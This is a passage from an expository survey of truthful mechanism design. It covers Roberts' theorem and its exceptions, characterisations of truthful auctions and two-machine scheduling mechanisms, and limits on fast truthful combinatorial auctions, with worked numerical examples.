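**The bonuses.** Suppose every agent has the same lead s for a over b. Then a beats b when s is above some threshold t(a,b), and b beats a when s is below it. The previous step implies that t(a,b) + t(b,c) = t(a,c), so each outcome x has a number κ(x), its bonus, such that t(a,b) = κ(b) − κ(a). In the example, t(a,c) is 1, because a lead of 1 for both agents adds 2 + 1 = 3 to the score of a, which just cancels the bonus of c. The bonus is 1 here instead of 3 because the method scales the weights to add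 up to 1.

For each outcome a, we add κ(a) to every agent's value for a. All thresholds are then zero, so a list that gives every agent the same tiny positive lead is enough for any outcome to beat any other. The step with three outcomes shows that adding this list to any list in S(a,b) gives a list in S(a,c). Repeating the argument shows that S(a,b) is the same set S for every pair of outcomes.

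The sum of any two lists in S is also in S. Half of a list in S is in S too. If α were in S but α/2 were not, lists just below α/2 would be in the mirror image of S, and so would their doubles. But these doubles are just below α, so they are also in S, which is impossible. S therefore contains the midpoint of any two of its lists, and it is convex. So is its mirror image. Two convex regions that fill the space between them can meet only along a flat border, so there are weights for which S consists of all lists with

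$$\sum_i w_i \alpha_i > 0.$$

No weight is negative, because a larger lead can never take a list out of S. Any outcome a that f selects scores at least as high as every other outcome once we include the bonuses.

### Two outcomes allow curved borders

With only two outcomes, there is no third one to add, and the border need not be flat. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the agents' leads for a over b, and select a whenever

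$$\alpha_1^3 + \alpha_2 > 0.$$

Suppose agent 1 prefers a by 2 and agent 2 prefers b by 5. Then 2³ − 5 = 3, which is positive, so a wins. Agent 1 would have won with any preference for a above the cube root of 5, about 1.71. It therefore pays about 1.71 more for a than it would for b, and gains about 0.29. Neither agent can influence its own threshold, so the mechanism is truthful. It is not an affine maximiser, because its border between a and b is curved and an affine maximiser's would be a straight line.

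The same formula fails with three outcomes. Suppose agent 1 values a, b and c at 0, 1 and 2, and agent 2 values them at 2.2, 1.1 and 0. Outcome a beats b, because −1 + 1.1 is positive, and b beats c for the same reason. But c beats a, because −8 + 2.2 is negative. The comparisons form a cycle, which never happens with weighted sums.

Many different two-outcome rules are truthful because an agent's type reduces to one number, its value for a minus its value for b. Carbajal and colleagues show that such a rule is truthful exactly when each agent has a cutoff that depends only on the others' reports, as in Myerson's lemma. Any continuous function of these differences that strictly increases in each of them can replace the formula above.

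Roberts' condition that every outcome can win matters less. If a designer excludes some outcomes in advance, the theorem still applies to the rest, provided at least three remain. Dobzinski and Nisan (2018), in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, call the resulting rules affine maximisers on a sub-range.

### Bounded values allow exceptions

The theorem also fails if everyone knows that all values lie between 0 and 1. Mishra and Sen give an example by Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu with two agents and three outcomes, a, b and c. The rule in this example first removes b if agent 1 values c at least 0.5 more than b. It then subtracts 1.5 from the total value of a and selects the remaining outcome with the highest total.

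Agent 2 can't affect whether the rule removes b, and it faces an ordinary affine maximiser over the outcomes that are left. For agent 1, there are two cases. If agent 2 prefers b to c by at most 0.5, the rule removes b only when c would beat or tie with it anyway, so the removal matters only in ties. If agent 2 prefers b to c by more than 0.5, a cannot win, because its score is always below 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and either b or c scores higher. The rule then picks c if agent 1 prefers c to b by at least 0.5, and b otherwise. Charging agent 1 0.5 more for c than for b makes this truthful.

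Suppose agent 1 prefers c to b by 0.4 and agent 2 prefers b to c by 0.6. The rule selects b. If both preferences are 1.5 times as strong, at 0.6 and 0.9, it selects c. No affine maximiser does this. When both agents care little about the choice between b and c, the rule selects whichever has the higher total value, so an affine maximiser that matched it would need equal weights for the two agents and equal bonuses for b and c. It would then select b both times.

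The exception depends on the bounds on the values, which keep a from winning. Suppose larger values are allowed, and agent 2 values a, b and c at 1, 0.9 and 0. If agent 1 reports 1.3, 0.1 and 0.7, the rule removes b, and a beats c by 0.8 to 0.7. If agent 1 reports 1.3, 0.05 and 0, the rule keeps b, which beats a by 0.95 to 0.8. Agent 1 has lowered its value for b and kept its value for a, yet the outcome has moved from a to b, which violates weak monotonicity.

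### How unrestricted values link the agents

If agents care only about their own share, as bidders in auctions usually do, the proof fails at its first step. In an example from Carbajal and colleagues, three agents each want one of three units of a good. An agent gets a unit if its value exceeds the sum of the other two agents' values minus 10. If all three value a unit at 9, each gets one, because 9 is more than 9 + 9 − 10 = 8. If all three value it at 11, nobody gets one, because 11 is less than 11 + 11 − 10 = 12. The mechanism is truthful because winners pay a threshold they cannot influence, but all three agents can lose their units when their values all rise.

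On the unrestricted domain, positive association of differences would prevent this. Here, if only agent 1's value rises from 9 to 11, the threshold for the other two rises from 8 to 10, and they lose their units while agent 1 keeps its own. Agent 1 is bossy, like machine 1 in the scheduling example with the factor r, so its truthfulness condition does not rule out the change.

With unrestricted values, agent 1 could raise its value for "everyone gets a unit" by more than its value for "only agent 1 gets one", and the rule could not then take the other agents' units away without violating weak monotonicity. Agents could also give very low values to all but two or three outcomes and choose any differences between their values for the remaining outcomes, so conditions on different pairs of outcomes have to hold for the same reports. The steps with two and three outcomes relied on this freedom.

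Nath and Sen describe the same difficulty in terms of the sets S(a,b). If an agent has the same share in a and b, its lead is always zero, so the possible lists of leads do not fill the space and cannot form a half-space. For tasks that can be split in any proportion, they avoid this by first comparing only allocations that differ in every agent's share. These allocations come arbitrarily close to any other, so they can extend the result to the whole set under their non-bossiness assumption.

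### Smaller domains where the theorem survives

Mishra and Sen show that bounds on the values do not make additional neutral rules implementable. A rule is neutral if it treats all outcomes alike. Their example is a city planner with no preference of her own between an opera house, a school and a park. If each agent's values for all outcomes can lie anywhere in one open interval, such as the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, then the implementable neutral rules are, apart from ties, exactly those that maximise a weighted sum of values without bonuses. The rule that sometimes removes b is not neutral, because it treats b and c differently.

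Their proof treats the agents' values for an outcome as a column of n numbers. Because the names of the outcomes don't matter, the rule's choices define a ranking of these columns. If every agent's value is higher in one column than in another, that column ranks higher. Adding the same list of numbers to two columns leaves their order unchanged. Together with continuity, these properties imply that a weighted sum of each column determines the ranking. If the rule must also treat all agents alike, it must maximise total value.

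Mishra and Sen also derive Roberts' theorem from the neutral version. For each outcome, they add a constant to all values, chosen to make the rule neutral. This step seems to need the unrestricted domain, because if values are bounded, adding a constant can push them past the bound.

Carbajal and colleagues keep the bonuses and ask how rich a domain has to be for such a characterisation to hold. In one of their domains, there are at least five outcomes, and each agent values two or more of them at zero and the others at any positive amounts. Only the agent knows which are which. For example, firms may compete for trade routes, where a route can be worthless to a firm if a certain rival gets another one. Every truthful rule on this domain with at least three possible outcomes is a lexicographic affine maximiser, even though the domain isn't convex. The domain is still rich in the sense that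 an agent's values for any three outcomes can differ by any amounts while its values for all the others are zero.

They also cover infinitely many outcomes, such as all possible sizes of a public project. If agents could assign arbitrary values to infinitely many outcomes, then for some reports no outcome would have the highest score, so the theorem would not describe any mechanism. The theorem is useful if values must vary continuously with the outcome and the set of outcomes is compact, like all sizes from 0 to 1 inclusive.

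When types are finite or otherwise discrete, the gaps between them allow truthful rules that are not affine maximisers. Lin and Tran (2017) prove in *Two-Player Incentive Compatible Outcome Functions Are Affine Maximizers* that, for two agents, a nontrivial perturbation of the type space can turn any such rule into an affine maximiser. According to Mishra and Sen, which domains allow an explicit formula for all implementable rules is a fundamental open question.

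### Utility that is not linear in money

The results so far assume that an agent's utility is its value minus its payment. In *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018) ask how much of the theory needs this assumption. They study deterministic truthful mechanisms that can select every outcome, never pay the agents, and never leave an honest agent worse off than if it got its least favourite outcome for free.

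Ma and colleagues call an agent's preferences parallel if the extra amount it would pay for outcome a instead of b does not depend on the price of b. An agent may mind each further payment more as its utility falls and still have parallel preferences. Roberts' theorem extends to agents with parallel preferences, with each agent's willingness to pay in place of its value. An agent's willingness to pay for an outcome is the payment at which it is indifferent between that outcome and getting its least favourite one for free.

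For example, an agent's preferences are not parallel if its utility is 10 − 2z when it pays z for a, and 6 − z when it pays z for b, perhaps because the payment for a falls due when money is short. The agent would pay up to 2 more for a than for b when b is free, but nothing extra when b costs 4. Ma and colleagues prove that if the domain contains all the usual linear preferences and just one type that is not parallel, the only mechanisms with the properties above are fixed-price dictatorships, in which one agent chooses from a list of outcomes with fixed prices and the others have no influence.

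The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that only dictatorships are truthful under much the same assumptions as Roberts' theorem, but without payments. Nath, in *Game Theory and Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, lists dictatorship as the affine maximiser that gives one agent all the weight and has no bonuses. Payments make the other weights possible, because an agent that must pay for its influence has a reason to report how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. The rule can then weigh one agent's gain against another's loss, which it cannot do from rankings alone.

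## What is known for auctions and scheduling?

Roberts' theorem does not cover most auctions and scheduling problems, because an agent who cares only about its own share must value many outcomes equally. If a seller divides two items among three bidders, there are nine possible allocations. Each bidder gets nothing in four of them, and so values those four equally, whatever the bidder's type. Economists say such a domain has no externalities.

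If Ada is also additive, two numbers determine her values for all nine allocations. A truthful mechanism then must satisfy far fewer conditions than on Roberts' domain, so more mechanisms are truthful.

### A truthful auction that is not an affine maximiser

Suppose Ada and Ben are additive bidders competing for two items. Ada wins each item exactly when her value for it exceeds the square of Ben's. If Ben values an item at 3, Ada's price for it is 9, so she gets it if she values it at 10 but not if she values it at 8. Ben's price is the square root of Ada's value, so if she reports 8, he gets the item for about 2.83. Neither bidder can influence their own prices, and an additive bidder can decide about each item without considering the other item. The auction is therefore truthful.

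Four outcomes can occur, and Roberts' theorem requires at least three, yet no affine maximiser makes the same choices as this mechanism. In an affine maximiser, the extra amount Ada has to pay for an item is a fixed multiple of Ben's value for it plus a constant, so it rises in equal steps as his value rises from 1 to 2 to 3. Here it rises from 1 to 4 to 9.

Roberts' proof compares two outcomes by giving all the others values so low that they cannot win, but additive bidders cannot report such values. Suppose Ada values two items at 10 in total and Ben values them at 6 in total. To compare "Ada gets both" with "Ben gets both", we would have to give low values to both ways of splitting the items. But the two splits together count each bidder's value for each item once, so their total values add up to 16. At least one split is therefore worth 8 or more, which exceeds the 6 from giving both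 items to Ben.

### Bidders who are not additive

The square rule fails if Ada is also allowed to report that a second item adds little to the first. Suppose the seller always sells both items and still charges Ada the square of Ben's value for each. Ada values item 1 at 6, item 2 at 5 and both together at 6.

If Ben values the items at 0.9 and 0.1, Ada's prices are 0.81 and 0.01. Item 1 gives her a utility of 5.19, item 2 gives her 4.99, and both give her 5.18, so she takes item 1 and Ben gets item 2. If Ben values the items at 2 and 1.5, her prices are 4 and 2.25. She now takes item 2, which gives her 2.75, and Ben gets item 1.

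No single menu of prices for Ben can produce both results. In the first case, he must choose item 2 even though he values item 1 at 0.8 more, so item 1 must cost at least 0.8 more than item 2. In the second case, he must choose item 1 but values it at only 0.5 more, so it can cost at most 0.5 more.

The conflict would not arise if Ada's prices were a fixed multiple of Ben's values. Her choice between the two items would then depend on the difference between his values, as his own choice does. When bidders choose between items, avoiding such conflicts therefore tends to require prices with the linear form of an affine maximiser.

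When there are two bidders and the seller must sell everything, Ada's share determines Ben's. The lack of externalities therefore no longer matters, and Lavi and colleagues did not have to assume independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 2008, Dobzinski and Sundararajan proved that every truthful auction for two subadditive bidders that always allocates all items is an affine maximiser. A subadditive bidder, like Ada in the last example, never values a bundle at more than the total value of its parts.

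The additive domain is an exception. Vidali (2011), in *Extending characterizations of truthful mechanisms from subdomains to domains*, showed that on practically any domain strictly larger than the additive one, the only truthful mechanisms that allocate all goods are affine maximisers. Vidali also studied when a characterisation of the truthful mechanisms for a small domain extends to a larger one without a new proof. If the small domain allows only affine maximisers, the characterisation extends for two agents, and for more agents if the mechanism also satisfies a condition called stability.

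### Auctions that may keep an item

Dobzinski and Nisan studied auctions of identical items in which the seller may keep some. For two bidders, they constructed truthful auctions that are not affine maximisers and that come within a factor 1 + ε of the highest total value, for any ε > 0. This surprised them, because they had expected any truthful auction with a good guarantee on total value to be an affine maximiser, as other results for two bidders seemed to suggest.

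These are called Triage auctions, because each bidder's menu depends on which of three ranges the other bidder's values fall into. The table shows Ben's menu in one such auction with two items. Ada, the other bidder, is in the low range if she values one item at no more than 20% of her value for two, and in the high range if she values it at 80% or more.

| Ada's value for one item and for two | Range | Ben's price for one item | Ben's price for two | VCG prices for Ben |
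|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | low | 8 | 10 | 9 and 10 |
| 5 and 10 | middle | 5 | 10 | 5 and 10 |
| 9 and 10 | high | 2.25 | 11.25 | 1 and 10 |

In the middle range, Ben is offered the VCG prices. In the low range, a single item costs him 80% of Ada's value for two, which is less than the VCG price. In the high range, both prices are above the VCG prices by the same amount, so that the pair costs Ada's value for one item divided by 0.8. Ada's menu depends on Ben's values in the same way.

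Suppose Ada values one item at 1 and two at 10, while Ben values one at 8.5 and two at 9. VCG would give both items to Ada, for a total value of 10. In the Triage auction, Ben buys one item for 8 and gains 0.5. Because Ben is in the high range, Ada faces a price of about 2.13 for one item and 10.63 for two, so she buys nothing and the seller keeps the other item. The total value is 8.5, which is within the auction's guarantee of a factor of 1.25.

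Ada and Ben never choose more than two items in total from their menus. In this example, Ben buys a single item only if his value for it is more than 80% of Ada's value for the pair, and Ada buys the pair only if his value is less than that, so both cannot happen.

The auction is not an affine maximiser. An affine maximiser that matched VCG whenever both bidders were in the middle range would need equal weights and no bonuses, so it would have given both items to Ada.

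For two bidders and two items, Dobzinski and Nisan also proved that Triage auctions, which include VCG, are the only truthful auctions that are scalable and have an approximation ratio below 2. An auction is scalable if the bidders' choice of currency makes no difference, so if one bidder's values all double, the other bidder's prices must double too. The proof works with prices instead of the allocation rule and uses the approximation guarantee at many steps, whereas Roberts needed no such guarantee.

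For m > 2 items, their description is partial. A scalable truthful auction with a ratio below 2 must coincide with an affine maximiser for bidders who get no value from a single item and value m − 1 items the same as m − 2. They proved this by reducing the larger auction to one with two items. They believe that the scalability assumption is unnecessary but could not remove it, and the only obstacle is the case of two bidders and two items.

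### Two machines

Two machines resemble two bidders in an auction that sells everything, but machines have additive costs, so rules like the square rule remain truthful. In *A characterization of 2-player mechanisms for scheduling*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Vidali determined what else is possible. They proved that if processing times may be negative, every decisive truthful mechanism divides the tasks into groups and handles each group independently. An affine minimiser, the cost version of an affine maximiser, allocates each group of two or more tasks. If a group has only one task, a threshold that depends on the other machine's time for that task determines which machine gets it.

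For example, a mechanism might assign tasks 1 and 2 by minimising total time plus a one-hour penalty for splitting them, and assign task 3 by the square rule.

The reason for this division is clearest with two tasks. Let the first machine's times be $t_1$ and $t_2$ and the second machine's times be $s_1$ and $s_2$. The mechanism pays the first machine $P_1$ for doing only task 1, $P_2$ for only task 2, $P_{12}$ for both and nothing for neither. These payments may depend on $s_1$ and $s_2$. The first machine accepts task 1 if $t_1 < P_1$ when it is not doing task 2, and if $t_1 < P_{12} - P_2$ when it is.

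Each of these thresholds for task 1 depends only on $s_1$. Suppose $P_1$ were 4 when $s_2 = 3$ and 6 when $s_2 = 7$, with $s_1$ unchanged. Let the first machine need 5 hours for task 1 and so many hours for task 2 that the second machine always does task 2. The second machine would then also do task 1 when $s_2 = 3$ but not when $s_2 = 7$. But its menu depends only on the first machine's times, which are the same in both cases. Given that menu and that it does task 2, whether it gains by also doing task 1 depends only on $s_1$, so its choice cannot change, except in a tie. A similar argument, in which the first machine always does task 2, covers the other threshold.

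The extra payment for doing both tasks, $c = P_{12} - P_1 - P_2$, is the gap between the two thresholds for task 1, so it depends only on $s_1$. It is also the gap between the two thresholds for task 2, so it depends only on $s_2$. It must therefore be a constant.

If c is zero, each task has a single threshold and the mechanism is task-independent. The threshold can be any function that never falls as the other machine's time rises, as long as the mechanism remains decisive.

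If c is positive, the first machine's regions for "both" and "none" share the border $t_1 + t_2 = P_{12}$. Because $P_{12}$ equals $(P_{12} - P_2) + P_2$, it is the sum of a function of $s_1$ and a function of $s_2$. The second machine faces the same choice between both tasks and none, which depends only on the sum $s_1 + s_2$. So $P_{12}$ cannot change when $s_1$ rises and $s_2$ falls by the same amount, and both functions must be straight lines with the same slope λ. The mechanism is therefore an affine minimiser in which the second machine's times have weight λ. If c is negative, the border between the regions for "only task 1" and "only task 2" leads to the same conclusion.

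This last step takes more care in the full proof, because the first machine's border applies when $s_1$ and $s_2$ are fixed, and the second's applies when $t_1$ and $t_2$ are fixed.

The affine minimisers with c ≠ 0 have no bounded approximation ratio. Suppose a mechanism minimises total time but adds a penalty of one hour if it splits the tasks. The first machine needs 0.01 and 0.5 hours for the two tasks, and the second needs 0.5 and 0.01. Giving each machine its faster task would take only 0.01 hours, but it scores 1.02 with the penalty, while giving both tasks to one machine scores 0.51. The mechanism therefore chooses a schedule that takes 51 times as long as necessary, and shrinking the 0.01-hour times makes the ratio arbitrarily large. Dobzinski and Sundararajan also proved that a truthful mechanism for two machines with a finite ratio must be task-independent.

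Among task-independent rules, only VCG achieves a ratio of 2 for two machines. Suppose the second machine needs s hours for task 1, and the first machine gets the task if its own time is less than f hours. Let the first machine need slightly less than f hours for task 1 and s hours for task 2, which the second machine cannot do in any reasonable time. The first machine gets both tasks and takes about f + s hours, although giving task 1 to the second machine would finish both in s hours. The ratio is at most 2 only if f is no larger than s. Now let the first machine need slightly more than f hours for task 1, and suppose only the second machine can do task 2, which takes it f hours. The same argument shows that f is no smaller than s. The threshold must therefore equal the other machine's time, as in VCG.

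Dobzinski and Shaulker (2020), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Truthful Scheduling*, gave a simple direct proof that no truthful mechanism for two machines and two tasks has an approximation ratio below 2. Their proof does not need a characterisation of the truthful mechanisms, but the characterisation also shows that VCG is the only one that achieves this ratio.

### All rules for two machines and two tasks

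Processing times are never negative, and this allows some truthful rules that the 2008 theorem excludes. In 2019, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács showed that every truthful rule for two machines, two tasks and non-negative times belongs to one of four classes, apart from possible exceptions when a time is exactly zero. They assumed only that the first machine can always avoid both tasks by reporting long enough times, a mild condition that Christodoulou and colleagues also used in 2020. A rule that violates this condition forces a task on the first machine however long it takes, so its approximation ratio is unbounded.

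Relaxed affine minimisers include the ordinary ones. Take the mechanism with the one-hour penalty for splitting. If the second machine's times add up to less than one hour, the mechanism never splits the tasks, because the penalty alone exceeds the cost of giving both to the second machine. The only question is which machine does both tasks, so the border can be curved. For example, the first machine might get both tasks whenever

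$$t_1 + t_2 < (s_1 + s_2)^2.$$

If the first machine's times add up to 0.5 and the second's to 0.6, the second machine gets both tasks, because $0.6^2 = 0.36$ is less than 0.5. The ordinary affine minimiser would give them to the first. The curved part joins the linear part where $s_1 + s_2 = 1$, because $1^2 = 1$. If times could be negative, the first machine could get a single task even when $s_1 + s_2$ is small, which would rule out the curve.

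The drawings (not to scale) show what the first machine gets for each of its reports. The first two show the relaxed affine minimiser just described.

```
Second machine: 2, 2       Second machine: 0.3, 0.3   Task-independent rule

t2                         t2                         t2
|    |                     |                          |      |
| 1  |    none             |\                         |  1   |  none
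|----\                     | \                        |      |
|     \                    |  \     none              |------+-------
|      \                   |   \                      |      |
| both  \-------           |    \                     | both |  2
|       |  2               |both \                    |      |
+---------------- t1       +-------------- t1         +-------------- t1
```

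When the second machine reports 2 for each task, the mechanism pays the first machine 1 for either task alone and 4 for both, so the diagonal border between the regions for "both tasks" and "neither task" runs from (1, 3) to (3, 1). When the second machine reports 0.3 for each task, the first machine gets either both tasks, for a payment of 0.36, or none. If the mechanism rewarded splitting the tasks instead of penalising it, the regions for "only task 1" and "only task 2" would share a diagonal border.

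Relaxed task-independent rules differ from ordinary ones only where thresholds jump. Suppose the first machine's threshold for each task is s if the second machine needs s < 1 hours for it, and s + 1 if s is more than 1. If the second machine reports exactly 1 for both tasks, the mechanism may use any thresholds between 1 and 2, and it may link the tasks. For example, it could pay the first machine 1.2 for either task and 3 for both. If each task takes the first machine 1.4 hours, it would then reject either task alone but accept both together. The mechanism can do this because the second machine, when it reports exactly 1 and the first machine's times lie between 1 and 2, is indifferent between doing each task and not doing it. These ties, which had to be set aside in the argument about thresholds, can occur at only countably many reports. Everywhere else the four regions meet at a point,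 as in the third drawing.

A one-dimensional rule uses at most two allocations. For example, both tasks may always go to the same machine, and the first machine gets them if $t_1 + t_2 < (s_1 + s_2)^2$, even for large times. The regions always look like those in the second drawing, and the border can follow any increasing function, as in an auction for a single item. The mechanism could also give task 2 to the second machine every time and let the two machines compete only for task 1, so that a vertical line separates the two regions.

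A constant rule ignores the reports of at least one machine. For example, the mechanism could offer the first machine 3 for task 1, 4 for task 2 or 6 for both, and give the second machine whatever is left for a fixed payment. The first machine's regions can have any of the shapes above, but they don't depend on what the second machine reports.

### Three or more agents

The threshold argument fails with three or more machines because the second machine may be bossy. A change in its time for task 2 can move task 1 between the first and third machines, so the first machine's threshold for task 1 can depend on that time.

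Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Vidali call a mechanism a threshold mechanism if a machine's threshold for each task depends only on the other machines' times, and not on its own times for other tasks. These are exactly the mechanisms in which a machine's payment is the sum of separate payments for its tasks. With two machines, threshold mechanisms are the same as task-independent mechanisms. With more machines, the class of threshold mechanisms is larger, since the threshold for one task may depend on the other machines' times for all tasks.

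*A characterization of 2-player mechanisms for scheduling* conjectures that for any number of machines, every decisive truthful mechanism divides the tasks into groups and allocates each group by an affine minimiser or a threshold mechanism. The groups need not be independent. In the paper's example with three machines, an affine minimiser allocates the first two tasks, but the first machine's time for one of them also influences whether the second or third machine gets the third task.

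The conjecture's list now seems incomplete. Kovacs and Vidali's list for two tasks includes task-independent mechanisms and "player-grouping minimizers", a class they discovered that generalises affine minimisers. One of their assumptions is strong monotonicity. In its usual form, this condition requires the weak monotonicity inequality to be strict whenever the outcome changes, which rules out bossiness.

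In *A Global Characterization of Envy-Free Truthful Scheduling of Two Tasks*, Christodoulou and Kovács narrow the list further by adding a fairness condition. They require mechanisms to be envy-free, meaning that no machine prefers another machine's tasks and payment to its own. Envy-free payments exist only if exchanging the machines' sets of tasks cannot reduce the total time. For two tasks and many machines, the only truthful envy-free mechanisms are affine minimisers with strong restrictions on their weights and constants.

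Another assumption is anonymity, which means that renaming the machines only renames them in the schedule. Dobzinski and Shaulker credit Ashlagi and others with proving that, for any number of machines n, no truthful anonymous mechanism can guarantee a ratio below n. The proof does not describe the anonymous mechanisms. Requiring a bounded ratio excludes fewer rules when there are more than two machines, as the example of the 100-hour task showed.

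### The geometry of one bidder's menu

Joswig and colleagues gave a complete geometric description for a single additive bidder and any number of items. They start with the cube whose corners are the bundles, give each corner a height equal to minus the price of its bundle, and take the lowest concave surface over the corners. The flat faces of this surface, projected back onto the cube, divide it into pieces. The bundles at the corners of each piece are exactly those whose regions meet at a common point.

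Suppose two items cost 2 each. The corners of the square then have heights 0 for nothing, −2 for each single item, and minus the price of the pair for both. If the pair costs 3, the midpoint between "nothing" and "both" is at −1.5, above the midpoint between the two single items at −2. The roof therefore folds along the diagonal from "nothing" to "both", and those two regions touch. If the pair costs 5, the midpoint between "nothing" and "both" is at −2.5, so the roof folds along the other diagonal and the regions for the two single items touch. If the pair costs 4, both midpoints are at −2, the roof is flat, and all four regions meet.

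Joswig and colleagues proved that the divisions of the cube obtained from such roofs are exactly those given by truthful menus. They extended Vidali's work on two and three items to any number, and their method also applies to scheduling. The method describes the possible menus for one bidder at a time, so it does not show how a menu has to change when a rival's report changes. With two decisive machines and two tasks, c is constant, so the borders can move but the type of arrangement never changes. With more agents, nobody has a comparable general rule for which arrangement may follow another.

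## How are limits on fast truthful auctions proved without a characterisation?

VCG reaches the highest total value for bidders of any kind, but it needs the exact optimum, which can take too long to compute. Ordinary algorithms, which assume that bidders answer honestly, can approximate the optimum instead, but combining an approximation with VCG payments usually destroys truthfulness. To prove that fast truthful auctions must do worse than fast ordinary algorithms, a researcher has to rule out every fast truthful mechanism that could do as well, without a description of all the truthful mechanisms.

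### What counts as fast

A bidder for 30 items can have more than a billion private numbers, so the mechanism has to use queries instead of collecting complete reports. In a value query, the bidder reports what a bundle is worth to them. In a demand query, the bidder is given a price for each item and reports which bundle they would buy. In the communication model, bidders may send any messages, and only the number of bits counts. A mechanism is fast if the number of queries or bits grows no faster than a fixed power of the numbers of items and bidders. Limits proved in the communication model hold even with unlimited computing power, because the model ignores computing time.

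The answer also depends on the kind of bidder. A bidder is submodular if an item adds less value the more items she already has. An XOS bidder has several additive price lists and values each bundle by the list that gives it the highest total. Every submodular bidder is XOS, and every XOS bidder is subadditive. The table shows the share of the highest total value that fast methods can guarantee in the communication model, using figures from Ron and colleagues and from Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*. Shares that depend on m leave out constant factors.

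| Bidders | Ordinary algorithms | Deterministic truthful mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Submodular | slightly above 0.63 | √(log m / m) |
| XOS | 0.63 | √(log m / m) |
| Subadditive | 0.5 | √(log m / m) |
| General | 1/√m | log m / m |

The last column lists the best known mechanisms, but nobody has proved them optimal. For many bidders in any of these classes, every limit on truthful mechanisms that Ron and colleagues know of also applies to ordinary algorithms.

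### Characterise, then optimise

A designer can keep VCG truthful by fixing a limited set of allocations before anyone reports, finding the best allocation in that set exactly, and computing VCG payments within the set. The usual proof of truthfulness still works because the set doesn't depend on the reports. Nisan and Ronen proved that every truthful mechanism with VCG payments is of this kind, called maximal-in-range, apart from differences that never affect the total value.

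*Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* (Dobzinski and Nisan, 2014) uses the idea to sell m identical items to n bidders. The mechanism packs the items into n² equal bundles, with an extra bundle for any remainder, and finds the best way to hand out whole bundles. For 900 items and three bidders, it uses nine bundles of 100. The amount of computation depends on the number of bundles, so it stays manageable even for billions of items.

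This mechanism guarantees half of the highest total value. Suppose the best allocation gives the three bidders 450, 260 and 190 items. If the first bidder accounts for at least half of the total value, giving her everything is enough. Otherwise the other two account for more than half, and they keep at least that value if they get 300 and 200 items and she gets none. In general, the bidder with the most items has at least m/n of them, which is more than enough to round up all the other bidders' shares.

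No fast mechanism with VCG payments can guarantee more than half of the best total value, even for two bidders. Suppose the fixed set of splits that such a mechanism chooses from leaves out the one that gives k items to Ada and the other m − k to Ben. If Ada values k or more items at 1, Ben values m − k or more at 1, and both value smaller amounts at 0, then the missing split has a total value of 2 and every other split has at most 1. If the set contains every split, the mechanism has to find the exact optimum, which can require learning almost all of a bidder's m values.

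The evidence that other deterministic mechanisms cannot beat one half is weaker. Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan showed that for two bidders, if the seller must allocate all the items, every truthful mechanism with a reasonable guarantee is maximal-in-range. Triage auctions fall outside this result because the seller may keep items, but they are not fast. The two-bidder characterisation that includes them assumes scalability. Babaioff and colleagues therefore still described the case for a limit of one half as "some evidence" in 2023. They note that fast randomised truthful mechanisms can get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

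Proofs that use a characterisation first describe all truthful mechanisms, ignoring speed, and then find the best fast one among them. This method worked for combinatorial public projects, in which all agents share k items chosen from m. If agents are honest, a simple greedy algorithm guarantees about 63% of the highest total value. In 2008, Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer proved that every truthful mechanism for this problem is based on VCG, and that no fast one can guarantee much more than 1/√m of that value. Their characterisation no longer applies if the mechanism may choose fewer than k items, even though this option doesn't help an ordinary algorithm, because extra items never lower anyone's value.

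For combinatorial auctions, the optimisation step is nearly complete. Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, showed that with m items, fast maximal-in-range mechanisms can guarantee at most a share of the optimal welfare of order log m/√m for submodular bidders and log m/m for general ones. The characterisation step is missing because many truthful auctions are not maximal-in-range.

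### A menu that is too hard to search

*An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (Dobzinski 2018, first presented in 2011) avoids the characterisation. A truthful mechanism must give each bidder the best entry on her menu, so it cannot be fast if that entry is sometimes too hard to find.

The result is that, for submodular bidders and any constant ε > 0, a truthful mechanism that guarantees a $1/m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ share of the highest total value from $m$ items needs exponentially many value queries. This also holds for universally truthful randomised mechanisms. With a million items and 20 bidders, a deterministic truthful mechanism that guarantees half of the highest total value needs more than $10^{300}$ value queries in the worst case. Without the truthfulness requirement, an algorithm by Vondrák guarantees about 63% with a polynomial number.

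The proof begins by showing that some menu must be very long. Suppose each of n bidders wants each of m items with probability 1/n. A wanted item is worth 1, and any other item is worth 1/m³. About 63% of the items have at least one bidder who wants them, so the best total value is about 0.63m.

Suppose every possible menu is short. A bidder's menu does not depend on her own values, so on average she wants only one in n of the items in any bundle on it. With few bundles to choose from, she is unlikely to find a large one in which she wants more than twice that share. Together the bidders would then get at most about 4m/n, which is far below 0.63m when n is large. A mechanism with a better guarantee must therefore sometimes offer a bidder exponentially many bundles.

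A long menu can still be easy to search. For example, if every item has its own price, an additive bidder can decide item by item. Dobzinski therefore groups the bundles by size and price and keeps the largest group, which still contains exponentially many bundles. All bundles in the group have the same size, and their prices differ by at most 1/m⁵. Any larger bundle that contains one of them costs at least 1/m³ more, because the bidders in this construction value every item at 1/m³ or more and would otherwise never take the smaller bundle.

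The last step gives the bidder a different submodular valuation, under which all bundles in the group are worth the same except for one secret bundle, which is worth 1/m⁴ more. This bonus is larger than any price difference within the group. Larger bundles either cost more and are worth no more than the secret one, or are worth much less. Smaller bundles are also worth much less. The secret bundle is therefore the best entry, and a truthful mechanism has to award it. But a value query about any other bundle in the group reveals only that it is not the secret one, so in the worst case the mechanism has to query almost all of them.

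An ordinary algorithm could ignore the bonus, since 1/m⁴ hardly affects the total value, but a truthful mechanism cannot.

The argument fails if the bidder can answer richer questions, because she knows her own valuation and could name the secret bundle. Randomised truthful mechanisms that use demand queries do much better than this limit. Many of them post a price for every item and let bidders buy in turn. Their guarantees have improved from a share of order 1/log² m in 2006 to 1/log log m for XOS bidders in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026).

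### Counting menus

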